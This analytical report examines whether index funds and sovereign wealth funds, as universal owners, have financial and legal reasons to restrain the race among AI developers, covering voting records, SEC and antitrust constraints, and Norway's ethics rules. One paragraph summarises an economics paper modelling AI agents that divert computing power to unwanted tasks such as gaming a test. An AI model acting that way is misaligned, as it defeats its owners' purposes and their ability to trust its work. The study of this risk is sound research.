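Most companies, including most large emitters, are private or have a controlling shareholder, so index funds can't direct them. The same is true of much of the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have been private for most of the race, and founders control Alphabet and Meta. But the private labs depend on listed companies for money and computing power, so index funds have more indirect influence over them than over a private coal mine. Microsoft's shareholders could, for example, ask what safety conditions it attaches to its support for OpenAI.

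Tallarita also argues that index funds bear only a fraction of the social cost of climate change, so they have a weak incentive to prevent it. Condon's lecture gave the example of BlackRock, whose estimated financial exposure to climate losses is about $8.2 billion, while the damage from its investments could exceed $900 billion once the wider social cost is included. Funds would have a stronger financial incentive to prevent an AI catastrophe that destroyed the whole market, because they would lose everything. Tallarita's argument applies in full to lesser harms from AI.

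His other objection is that one manager runs dozens of funds with conflicting interests. Suppose a manager runs a broad fund with 20% in hyperscalers and a technology fund with 60%. Their break-even probabilities, using the figures from the first calculation, are 1% and 3%. If racing adds 2 percentage points of risk, the first fund's clients lose money and the second fund's clients gain. The manager could vote the two funds' shares differently, but a private conversation with Amazon's board can hardly serve both. Tallarita adds in *Fiduciary Deadlock* that company directors and controlling shareholders have duties that conflict in similar ways, and concludes that only giving up portfolio primacy would end the deadlock.

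Delaware law, which governs Amazon and Alphabet, adds to the difficulty. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a court held that directors owe their duty to their own company and need not protect shareholders' other investments. Directors still have considerable freedom, and *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) reads the ruling as allowing them to consider diversified investors' wishes when choosing a strategy. Other scholars think the law forbids a board from openly sacrificing its company's value to benefit other firms. A board takes less legal risk if it delays a model because an accident would ruin the company's reputation than if it does so to protect competitors' profits.

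In *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?* (2023), Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, also law professors, question both the incentives and the competence of universal owners. They point out that managers promise clients that sustainable funds will do good and also match the returns of ordinary ones. This is hard when the harmful industry is the most profitable. In 2022 oil and gas shares rose by 57% while the S&P 500 fell by 19%. Managers who restrained AI companies while AI shares were rising would run a similar commercial risk, and their fees give them little reason to take it.

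Goshen and Hamdani argue that climate change affects the whole market, but cutting emissions takes a different plan for each company. Index managers are good at applying one policy to thousands of companies but bad at designing such plans. Nobody should expect Vanguard to decide when a Gemini model is safe to release. But a manager could make some useful requests without that knowledge, such as asking all the developers to accept the independent audits and the pause that Amodei proposed. Gordon notes that institutions already apply uniform policies, such as opposing extra votes for founders, without studying what would suit each firm.

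Goshen and Hamdani consider lobbying for regulation a much better remedy for universal owners to pursue than stewardship. This criticism doesn't refute the financial argument. If protecting the portfolio requires a common rule, a universal owner has a financial reason to support that rule in Washington as well as at annual meetings.

### Why each owner leaves the work to others

An owner that persuades a company to slow down pays for the whole campaign, while every other investor shares the benefit. Suppose a pension fund has $50 billion and could spend $1 million on a campaign with a 5% chance of success. Success would reduce the probability of a total loss by one in 10,000, which is worth $5 million to the fund. With a 5% chance of success, the campaign is worth only $250,000 to the fund, so the fund has good reason not to run it. The same campaign is worth $100 million, a hundred times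 its cost, to a group of investors with $20 trillion, but it won't happen if each fund considers only its own money.

The fund would also achieve less by pressing one company than by pressing all of them. In Gan's model, if one laboratory cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, its two competitors reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race in this model, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

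Investors can also respond to a systemic danger without trying to reduce it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which companies' AI agents divert computing power to tasks their owners don't want, such as gaming a test. The more they divert, the more likely a loss that hits every company. Investors take this danger into account when they value AI capacity, but each treats its probability as fixed, because one investor's decision barely changes it. They therefore tend to build too much, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

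Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also gives a reason not to demand cuts in AI capacity everywhere. In an example with two industries, more AI capacity for making consumer devices raises the price of software, so AI agents in the software industry do more useful work and total diversion falls. Moving some money from AI capacity to verifying what the agents do can help without reducing useful production, so verification spending is a better subject for shareholders to raise than total capital spending. However, the model doesn't include a race between developers, and Pinter's central estimates suggest that the common danger adds little to diversion for now.

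The free-rider problem is a better excuse for not organising a campaign than for voting badly. A large manager already pays people to vote and to meet directors, so it can ask Amazon and Microsoft the same question about safety tests at almost no extra cost. Partners are also easier to find when a few institutions hold much of the market.

### How investors apply the argument to AI

Institutional investors began to use this reasoning about AI in 2025 and 2026, though mostly for harms short of catastrophe. Federated Hermes' *Stewardship 2026 Outlook* (2025) lists AI among the forces that will shape the year, and says that universal owners need good absolute returns, not just better returns than other investors. A fund that falls by 50% when the market falls by 60% has done well by the usual measure, but its pensioners are still much poorer. The firm therefore wants stewardship to include work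 on public policy.

Railpen, which manages pensions for British railway workers, comes closest to applying the whole argument. It has published a framework for judging how companies manage AI risks and offers it to other investors, because it recognises that improving its own approach won't achieve the change that universal owners need. Sharing the framework is a sensible response to free-riding, since it makes it easier for other funds to act. Railpen has also committed to following longer-term developments in AI.

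Some American pension funds have written AI into their voting rules. According to *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026), CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, added a policy in April that allows it to withhold votes from directors who fail to oversee AI risks. San Francisco's public pension fund will vote against directors if poor supervision leads to misuse of AI that harms shareholder value. CalPERS could read its policy to cover a company that raised its own share price by endangering everyone else, which San Francisco's wording would not obviously cover.

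A founder's control can make a vote unwinnable at Meta, as it can at Alphabet. Universal Asset Owners reports that the most popular AI proposal at Meta's May 2026 meeting received about 27% of the vote, while Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 61%.

Researchers are only beginning to study what investors could do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. It concludes that people who work on AI governance pay little attention to investors.

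### A financial reason is not yet blame

An owner can ignore a financial reason to restrain the AI race without wronging the public. If a fund's only mistake is to earn its clients less than it could have, it has wronged its clients. Gordon makes this kind of criticism when he writes that pension managers who neglect systematic risk fall short of their own objective. Whether the fund has also wronged the public depends on what it contributed, what it knew and what alternatives it had.

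The financial argument matters most for judging what else managers could have done. Managers often say that their duty to clients forbids them to put social goals ahead of returns. If racing makes a diversified portfolio less valuable, that same duty gives them a reason to oppose the race and cannot excuse supporting it. A manager that supported the race after concluding that it would cost its clients money would have failed both its clients and the public.

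Reasonable people disagree about *p* and *s*, and a manager that made the comparison carefully might honestly expect faster medical research or higher productivity to outweigh a small added risk. A large institution that never made the comparison is harder to defend, and this disagreement doesn't excuse it.

A calculation in favour of racing doesn't settle the moral question either. Suppose racing adds half a percentage point to the chance of extinction and the owner's break-even point is 1%. The owner then profits from racing, but billions of people face a risk of death that they didn't accept, and most of them receive no investment return for it. To justify supporting racing, the owner would need a reason that those people could also accept, such as good evidence that faster AI would save more lives than it put at risk.

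## BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street: how they vote and what limits them

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run the largest index funds in the United States. The biggest shareholder in about 88% of S&P 500 companies is one of these three, and together they cast roughly a quarter of the votes at those companies' meetings, according to Universal Asset Owners' *Stewardship at Scale* (2026). They have supported very few proposals about AI. They say their duty is to earn returns for their clients, not to pursue political goals. The law also limits how hard they may press a company.

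### Votes on AI, 2023 to early 2025

*Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025) compared how 35 asset managers voted on 15 AI proposals at US companies between December 2023 and March 2025. Vanguard and State Street supported none of them, and BlackRock supported one. Eight of the proposals were at Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon. The table gives BlackRock's votes on those eight, with its published reasons shortened.

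| Meeting | Proposal | BlackRock's vote | BlackRock's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | Against | Disclosure sufficient or already improving |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI and human rights | Against | Policies in place or already improving |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Audit committee oversight of AI | Against | Policies in place |
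| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Against | Disclosure sufficient or already improving |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | For | Support may speed up progress on social issues |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI for oil and gas production | Against | Unclear, too prescriptive, outside shareholders' role or too constraining |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Against | Disclosure sufficient or already improving |
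| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the data used to train AI | Against | Disclosure sufficient or already improving |

BlackRock gives stock reasons for its votes, which makes them hard to check. It used the same sentence for six of the 15 proposals, on subjects as different as misinformation and training data. The sentence covers both companies that already disclose enough and companies that are still improving, so a reader can't tell which BlackRock thought Microsoft was. Aberdeen, a Scottish manager, was more specific, saying it supported the data proposal because Microsoft had pledged to prevent copyright infringement without giving a detailed strategy. But it opposed both misinformation proposals at Microsoft after looking at what the company published. Stewart and Meng's selection of published reasons includes none from Vanguard or State Street.

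The asset managers' votes decided the result on the data proposal at Microsoft. Changing the result would have required switching the votes of 690 million shares, and Vanguard and BlackRock together held far more than that. Vanguard almost certainly voted most of its shares against the proposal, because abstentions at the meeting totaled only about a third of its stake.

Running index funds does not force a manager to vote this way. Geode, which votes the shares held by Fidelity's index funds, supported more of the 15 proposals than BlackRock did. On average, the 20 American managers in the study supported 30% of the proposals, and the 15 European managers supported 77%. Stewart and Meng found no manager that opposed a proposal on the ground that AI was immaterial.

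BlackRock and State Street used to support many more social and environmental proposals than they do now. In the two years to March 2023, BlackRock backed 55% of 100 important ones, State Street 60% and Vanguard 28%, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Proxy-Voting Insights* (2023). Other investors have since become less willing too, and average support fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025, according to the Forum's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026).

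The three managers can together defeat a proposal that most other investors want. Morningstar's *What Would Happen to ESG Proposals* describes five proposals from 2023 that won just over a third of independent shareholders' votes. The three managers held 30% to 40% of those votes and opposed all five. If a proposal wins 34% of the independent vote and the three managers hold 35% and oppose it, its support among the other independent shareholders is 34 ÷ 65, or about 52%.

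### What the totals reveal about 2025 and 2026

Stewart and Meng's comparison ends before the most recent meetings. US funds must report their votes for each year to June on Form N-PX by the end of August, so their votes at Microsoft in December 2025 and at Amazon and Alphabet in spring 2026 belong in the August 2026 filings. The companies' own vote totals rule out some ways a manager could have voted, because a manager can't have cast more votes for a proposal than the proposal received.

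| Proposal | All votes in favour | Vanguard's votes | BlackRock's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 2025: AI training data | 684 million | about 718 million | about 602 million |
| Microsoft 2025: AI for oil and gas | about 448 million | about 718 million | about 602 million |
| Alphabet 2026: audit committee oversight of AI | 461 million | about 496 million | about 355 million |
| Alphabet 2026: water use and AI | 185 million | about 496 million | about 355 million |

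Vanguard cannot have voted its whole stake for any of these four proposals, and BlackRock cannot have done so for the oil and water proposals. BlackRock is very unlikely to have done so for the other two, because its stake would have made up more than three quarters of all the votes in favor. The Alphabet stakes are rough because they come from February 2024 filings. Both managers also now let some clients choose how their part of a fund votes.

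The vote totals do not show how the three managers voted on the human rights proposals at Microsoft in 2025. Each proposal won enough support for any one of them to have backed it, but not enough for all three to have done so. Their votes on Alphabet's data and misinformation proposals and Amazon's climate proposal in 2026 are just as uncertain, although Raimonde reports that all three have pulled back from climate measures of this kind.

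BlackRock's overall record suggests that its approach to voting did not change in 2025. Its *2025 Global Voting Spotlight* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, reports that BlackRock supported about 11% of shareholder proposals worldwide, the same as the year before. That period includes Alphabet's June 2025 meeting, where shareholders rejected proposals on the risks of AI to free speech, public welfare and human rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025).

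### What the managers' policies promise

BlackRock applies its Benchmark Policies to about three quarters of its clients' shares. These policies are "focused solely on advancing clients' financial interests" and concentrate on risks that could noticeably affect a company's value. Vanguard describes its policies as centred on "corporate governance practices associated with long-term investment returns". Under either standard, a manager could vote against directors who supervise AI badly enough to endanger the company. But both standards are too general for a director to know which failures of AI oversight would lose her the managers' votes, whereas the policy CalPERS adopted in April 2026 at least names AI risks as a reason to withhold a vote.

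The foreword to BlackRock's voting report mentions AI as one of several "mega forces" that are increasing demand for capital and creating opportunities for investors.

BlackRock has many chances to ask about the dangers as well. Its stewardship team held 2,584 meetings with 1,950 companies in the year to June 2025, and 2,145 of them touched on strategy, purpose and financial resilience. It also voted in more than 70,000 director elections and declined to support about a tenth of them, most often because it thought a board lacked independence.

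### A small fee on a large gain

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that index managers have weak reasons to do stewardship well. As Universal Asset Owners summarises the argument, the manager pays for serious engagement while the benefit spreads across the whole market.

Suppose an index fund manager charges a fee of 0.05% a year and its clients own 8% of a company. It spends $2 million persuading the board to fix a problem, and the company's value rises by $12.5 billion. The manager's clients gain $1 billion, which is 500 times the cost. The manager's fee income rises by 0.05% of that $1 billion, or $500,000 a year, so it needs four years to recover its money. The other shareholders gain $11.5 billion without paying anything. They include the clients of rival index funds, so the manager cannot use its success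 to attract customers.

An asset manager has little financial incentive to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, even one that would destroy the manager too. Suppose a manager holds $10 trillion in index funds and charges 0.05%, which earns it $5 billion a year. If it could lower the chance of losing everything by one in 100,000, its clients would gain an average of $100 million, but the manager would save an expected $50,000 in annual fees, less than the salary of one good analyst.

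Bebchuk and Hirst also think index managers have reasons to side with executives. Index managers want to run large companies' employee retirement plans, and they risk a political backlash if they seem too powerful. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) recounts one such backlash, in which Texas blacklisted BlackRock over environmental and social investing. The firm has since won back the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them. In September 2026 John Kelly, its head of corporate affairs, called the data centre boom a "generational" opportunity for the firm. BlackRock therefore stands to gain from the AI build-out beyond its index funds, though this doesn't prove that it votes with that in mind.

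The fee argument explains well why the managers give stock sentences as reasons for their votes, because a considered reason takes staff time. It explains the votes themselves less well, since voting for a proposal takes no more staff time than voting against it, and other index managers with low fees supported more proposals. Deference to executives explains the votes better. The managers reply that their engagement programmes and published policies show that their stewardship is getting deeper. They are right that an incentive to do little does not prove that they did little.

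### What managers owe their clients

BlackRock is a fiduciary, meaning it must act in its clients' interests, and the law requires it to vote in a way that fits their investment objectives. Some of those clients fear AI, others hope it will cure their diseases, and most hired an index manager for a cheap fund rather than for its opinions. If the staff of three firms used a quarter of the country's shareholder votes to slow AI because they found it frightening, they could harm people who never chose them for that purpose. Managers therefore have a good reason not to vote on their private convictions.

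Voting with the board also has effects, and a manager can be cautious without breaching its duty to clients. It can act on the universal owner argument for purely financial reasons. It can also ask Alphabet's directors whether an accident with a new model could ruin the company, which is a question about returns that any shareholder might ask.

A manager's duty to its clients is a weaker defence where racing would enrich them by endangering other people. Acting for a client does not usually give someone the right to do what the client could not rightly do alone. A saver may not expose strangers to a serious risk of death for a slightly larger pension, so a manager cannot justify doing it on the saver's behalf. The manager can still say that its clients and the law expect it to consider only returns. That reduces its blame, because knowingly giving up clients' money to protect others would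 carry a real legal risk.

### How a large shareholder loses its passive status

Anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of a US company's voting shares must report it to the SEC. An investor filing the full report, Schedule 13D, must disclose its plans for the company and update the report within two business days of an important change. An investor that isn't trying to influence control may file the much shorter Schedule 13G. Index managers depend on the short form because they hold over 5% of thousands of companies and trade their shares every day.

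On 11 February 2025 the SEC's staff narrowed the conditions for using the short form. A shareholder may still tell a company's managers what it thinks and how its views could affect its votes. But it may lose the right to use the form if it presses them to adopt a specific measure, for example by implying that it will vote against directors unless they change a social or environmental policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies after the change. BlackRock now says it complies and doesn't use meetings to control companies.

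So Vanguard can ask Microsoft's directors how they decide whether a model is safe to release. If the answers are poor, it can vote against a director and publish its reason afterwards. But it risks its status if it warns the directors that it will vote against them unless they postpone the model. The rule makes large managers less effective, because a board is more likely to act when it knows the consequences of doing nothing.

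State Street has more freedom at Microsoft. It owns about 4%, which is below the 5% threshold, so it has no passive status there to lose.

### The executive order on proxy advisers

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14366 about proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis. It directs the SEC to review its rules on these firms and to consider whether they should register as investment advisers. The SEC must also consider whether investors who coordinate their votes through an adviser form a "group". A group's members add their shares together for the 5% test, so a small investor could exceed the threshold. The order directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for antitrust violations by the advisers. As Lewis and colleagues point out, it also asks the SEC to consider curtailing environmental and social proposals.

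The order instructs government agencies and does not forbid BlackRock or anyone else to support an AI proposal. The three managers employ their own analysts, so they need the advisers less than a small pension fund does. But the order gives them another reason to avoid coordinating with other investors, and BlackRock already states that it does not act collectively in voting shares.

### Texas's lawsuit over coal

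On 27 November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in a federal court in Texas, and two more states joined later. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the states claim that the three managers bought large stakes in competing coal companies. *Texas reaches $30M settlement in coal suit against Vanguard* (Farah, 2026) puts the number of companies at eight. The states also claim that the managers joined climate initiatives whose members promised to work for lower emissions, then used their votes and influence to press the companies to mine less coal. They say that output fell in certain markets between 2019 and 2022, and that prices rose.

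The states rely mainly on two federal laws. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, so the states need to show that the managers agreed to act together. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquiring or using shares in a way that may substantially reduce competition. Section 7 doesn't require an agreement, but it exempts shares held only as an investment.

The managers deny all the states' claims. BlackRock called the case "absurd" and told the court that coal output had fallen because power stations wanted less coal, according to ESG Today's *Vanguard Pays $29.5 Million to Settle Multi-State Anti-ESG Lawsuit* and the case timeline in Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The federal government sided with the states in May 2025.

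At a hearing that June, Judge Jeremy Kernodle questioned whether pressing companies for fuller climate disclosures was enough to support the case. On 1 August 2025 he dismissed three of the 21 counts and let the rest go ahead, Legal Newsline reports. He found that the states had "identified enough circumstantial evidence" to suggest an agreement (Insurance Journal, 2025). The evidence he cited included when the managers joined a climate initiative, their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change", and votes against coal company directors over poor climate disclosure. He also held that, for now, the managers did not qualify for the exception for passive investors.

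At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims are plausible, assuming the facts the states allege are true. Kernodle did not find that the managers had conspired or that they had caused coal output to fall.

Vanguard settled the states' coal lawsuit on 25 February 2026 for $29.5 million and a set of promises, without admitting wrongdoing. BlackRock and State Street are still defending the case. In March they asked the judge to dismiss the claims based on electricity buyers, arguing that those buyers are too far removed from the coal market, and they were still arguing this in May. NTD's *Vanguard, World's 2nd Largest Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States* reports that the trial is due in 2028. Texas may handle the case differently before then, because Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the November 2026 election for state attorney general, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan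 Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. The other states could continue without Texas.

### What Vanguard may still ask

Vanguard's promises last five years and cover the American shares held by the US funds it manages itself. They do not cover its funds based abroad, where stewardship codes often ask more of investors. Under the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), Vanguard will not:

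- try to direct a company's business strategy or operations;
- nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals or ask other shareholders for their votes;
- sell shares, or threaten to, in order to make a company do something;
- remain a member of PRI or join groups that set emissions targets.

At the start of each meeting, Vanguard must also tell the company that its support for directors does not depend on anything they discuss. Vanguard cannot reveal how it intends to vote, a restriction that goes beyond the SEC's guidance.

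Lawyers and politicians disagree about how much Vanguard's promises change. *Attorney General Hilgers Secures Industry-Changing Agreement from Vanguard* (2026), from the Nebraska Attorney General's Office, calls them the strongest in the industry. *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, argues that they mostly restate normal practice. The promise about strategy is probably the most important for AI, because Vanguard would almost certainly break it by asking Alphabet to postpone a Gemini model.

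The agreement still allows Vanguard to raise safety questions. Vanguard may vote and speak to directors about how a board supervises risk, and about SEC-required disclosure of material risks, to protect long-term value "at the particular company in question". This wording fits poorly with the universal owner argument, which depends on harm to the rest of the portfolio. But elsewhere the agreement defines Vanguard's goal as the best long-term return for each fund, which would seem to let it consider such harm. Vanguard's safest course is to ask Alphabet about accidents that would hurt Alphabet itself, as a catastrophe certainly would.

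### Would asking AI developers to slow down break the same law?

If the three managers agreed to ask Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon to postpone their next models by 90 days, the agreement would look much like the coal case. The managers own large stakes in competitors, and they would be acting together. For three months, customers would have fewer new products to choose from, which might keep prices higher. A shared fear of catastrophe could even count against the managers, as their shared concern about the climate did.

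Good intentions would not necessarily protect the three firms from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Shareholders who asked rival AI companies to stop racing because racing is dangerous would be making an argument very similar to the engineers'.

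Some of the managers' defences would be stronger than in the coal case. It would be hard to prove that the managers had caused a delay at Alphabet, because Page and Brin can ignore them there. A delay also differs from a lasting cut in production. But these points might help only at trial, after years of expensive litigation.

Requests for safety measures are easier to defend, because a company can test a model more thoroughly and still sell as much of it as customers want. Courts usually weigh a safety standard's benefits against its effect on competition, but they condemn a plain agreement between rivals to produce less without considering its benefits. Safety measures can still restrict supply, since a two-month audit delays a release by two months unless the developer starts it earlier. The coal ruling also shows that even requests for disclosure can become evidence if a court thinks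 they were part of a plan to reduce output. An owner should avoid asking rival developers for their release dates or future computing plans, because sharing that information could help them coordinate.

The table gives a rough ranking of what common owners might do.

| Action | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One manager asks one board how it weighs safety against competition | Very low |
| One manager asks each developer separately to accept independent audits | Low |
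| Several managers agree to vote against directors whose companies refuse audits | Considerable |
| Several managers ask all the developers to delay their models together | High |
| Several managers ask Congress to require audits or a pause | Very low |

The last action is safe because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law doesn't punish people for jointly seeking a law, even one that would reduce competition. This is also the remedy Amodei wants. Investors have already organised on milder AI questions. According to Hong, a coalition on ethical AI represented more than $8.5 trillion by February 2024.

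### What the managers could have done

The managers had several lawful options that required little of them, and the legal limits came too late to explain most of their record. All eight votes at Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in the first table took place before the SEC's staff changed their guidance, and five took place before Texas sued. The limits also concern pressure and coordination, so a manager that decides alone to support a report on AI runs little legal risk. There is still some risk, because the states used voting records in the coal case.

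BlackRock could have added a question about competition and safety testing to meetings it was already holding. Hiring five specialists to help, at $400,000 each, would have cost $2 million a year. That is about 0.06% of the $3.45 billion that a 0.05% annual fee would bring in on the $6.9 trillion of listed shares BlackRock managed in June 2025. Weak incentives might keep a manager from hiring the specialists, but the expense would still be reasonable for a firm whose clients have trillions of dollars at stake.

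All three could also have published the standard of AI oversight they expect from a board, applied it to every company and voted against directors who didn't meet it. A manager can follow a general policy like this without threatening anyone. And each could have told Congress whether it thought a common rule on audits would protect its clients' savings.

These options vary by manager. Vanguard has had the fewest since February 2026, but it accepted those restrictions to end the lawsuit. It had more freedom during the three years before. State Street had no passive status to protect at Microsoft, so it has less reason than the others for any silence there.

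The managers' votes against AI reports account for little of any blame they bear, because none of those reports was about the pace of development. Their private conversations with directors matter more, but voting records do not show them. BlackRock deserves little blame if it pressed Microsoft's board about the race and then opposed a report on training data. But if any of the three never raised the race with a board, the law and its duty to clients are poor excuses, because both allowed it to do so.

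## Norway's sovereign wealth fund: voting, excluding and staying invested

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has fewer excuses than BlackRock or Vanguard. It belongs to a single state, so its manager doesn't have to reconcile clients' conflicting wishes. Norway's parliament has given it both a financial and an ethical duty. It votes its own shares and announces its votes before each meeting. Until November 2025 it could also exclude companies for serious misconduct. Norway then suspended new exclusions, largely because its finance minister feared they would force the fund to sell Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon.

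### What the fund owns and asks for

The fund invests Norway's oil and gas income abroad. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of the central bank, runs it under the finance ministry's rules. In October 2025 it was worth about 20,000 billion kroner, or $2 trillion, and held shares in almost 8,500 companies. Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024) puts the fund's share of all listed stocks at 1.5%, and few investors better fit the description of a universal owner. At the end of June 2025 it owned 1.35% of Microsoft, a stake worth about $50 billion. It largely follows an index, so its percentage stakes in Alphabet and Amazon are probably similar.

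Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) set out what it expects of companies that use AI in August 2023. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, and head of governance, Carine Smith Ihenacho, wrote that AI would probably bring great opportunities but also "severe and uncharted risks", and that its pace made those risks hard to predict and manage. According to Morrison's summary of the document, *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations* (2023), NBIM wants directors who understand AI well enough to oversee it, systems that companies can explain, and robust risk management. NBIM's *Consumer interests* (2024) adds human oversight and control to these expectations.

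A developer that rushed its safety tests would presumably not meet the expectation on risk management, so NBIM could raise the AI race with Alphabet's board without writing a new policy. The document also shows that the fund's managers were thinking about the speed of AI development in 2023, when many investors could still claim to be unaware of it.

Tangen was also urging companies to adopt AI. In Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023), he says that a company that ignored it "would disqualify themselves as being complete morons". A bank that uses AI for its paperwork becomes a customer of the companies in the frontier race, but does not join the race itself. Encouraging such use contributes much less to the race than re-electing Microsoft's board does.

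### The data privacy proposal at Alphabet

NBIM's best-known vote on AI came at Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026. Zevin Asset Management led a coalition of more than 40 investors supporting Proposal 11. According to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026), the investors together managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company.

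The investors wanted a report on how gaps in Alphabet's oversight of customer data could let governments use its cloud and AI services for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting, with recommendations for reducing the risk. The proposal cited Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, as an example. Zevin's Marcela Pinilla wanted to know whether Google can see how governments use the tools they buy, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. The investors were more worried because in 2025 Google had replaced its pledge to avoid weapons and certain kinds of surveillance with a general promise to develop AI responsibly.

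Members of the coalition also gave financial reasons. Kamil Zabielski of the Norwegian manager Storebrand pointed to legal costs and reputational damage. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad, a Muslim investment firm, feared that Alphabet would struggle to recruit talented people who had pledged not to work there.

NBIM's support gave the campaign much more weight. If NBIM owned between 1% and 1.5% of Alphabet, its holding was worth $44 billion to $66 billion, at least twenty times the coalition's stake. Pinilla said the announcement showed that the proposal was more than "a handful of investors picking on Alphabet".

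The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, and JLens, an investment adviser that applies Jewish values, urged shareholders to vote against the proposal. They argued that its focus on Project Nimbus singled out Israel. This was a fair criticism of the filers' example, but the report they requested would have covered other governments too.

Alphabet's board replied that the company already had a "robust, multi-layered framework for data privacy and security" and disclosed enough about it. This did not fully answer Pinilla, because a company can protect data well without knowing what its customer does with it.

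The proposal won 744 million votes, or 6.0% of the certified total. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates outside support at 18.5%. NBIM probably supplied about a tenth of the votes in favour. Even without them, the proposal would have cleared the 5% threshold for resubmitting it in 2027, if the SEC's rule remains in force.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) acted on its own published standards here. In *Human rights*, it tells boards to understand and account for the wider consequences of their operations. But Proposal 11, like the human rights proposals at Microsoft, put no pressure on Alphabet to slow its AI development.

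### NBIM's votes at Microsoft

In December 2025 NBIM supported the request for a report on Microsoft's data centres in countries with serious human rights problems. It also opposed Satya Nadella's pay and his re-election. It voted against his re-election because it thinks a chief executive should not also chair the board, not to protest against his AI strategy. An independent chair would still be better placed to question that strategy.

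NBIM's support for all ten directors on one Alphabet ballot reveals no more about its view of the race.

NBIM has more legal room to ask such questions than the largest American managers because it owns far less than 5% of each company and so has no passive-investor status to lose. It also routinely reveals how it intends to vote, which Vanguard has promised not to do. When NBIM opposes a board, revealing this a few days early gives the board time to respond and other investors time to follow.

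### How Norway suspended new exclusions

The fund has had ethical guidelines since 2004. They rule out some products, such as tobacco and certain weapons, and allow the exclusion of companies that contribute to serious wrongs such as war crimes, gross corruption or severe environmental damage. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and made recommendations to the board of Norges Bank, the central bank, which made the decisions. *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*, published by the Council, reports 88 exclusions on its advice over those years.

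In August 2025 the fund excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar because its bulldozers were used in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department said it was very concerned. On 23 October the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, told parliament that the guidelines needed a review. His speech appears in that day's issue of *Stortingstidende*, the parliament's official record (Stortinget, 2025).

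Stoltenberg argued that civilian and military technology had become harder to tell apart, because the same cloud services support office work and weapons systems. A UN investigator had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in a report on companies connected with Israel's occupation and the war in Gaza, and the Council had said it was examining several technology companies. Stoltenberg said the fund could hardly remain a global index fund if it could not own the world's largest companies. The seven most valuable made up 16% of its shareholdings. Without them, the fund would have been worth 1,140 billion kroner, or nearly 6%, less after five years.

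Parliament voted on 4 November, the day the governing Labour Party presented its proposals. Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) gives the result as 85 to 17. A letter from the finance ministry, Finansdepartementet's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025), put the decision into effect three days later:

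- The criteria for misconduct stay the same, and the Council continues to monitor companies.
- The Council may no longer recommend excluding a company or placing it under observation, and Norges Bank may not decide to do so.
- The Council instead passes its concerns to Norges Bank, which can talk to the company, vote, or sell shares under its ordinary investment mandate.

The interim rules apply until Norway adopts a new framework. Companies the fund had already excluded stay excluded unless Norges Bank readmits them.

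### Would the fund have had to sell?

The prospect of selling the technology companies was central to the suspension. Stoltenberg told Bloomberg that Caterpillar's exclusion risked becoming a "template", and the technology holdings he was worried about were worth up to $230 billion (*Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause*, 2025).

Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council in protest, says in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the decision "had no root in reality".

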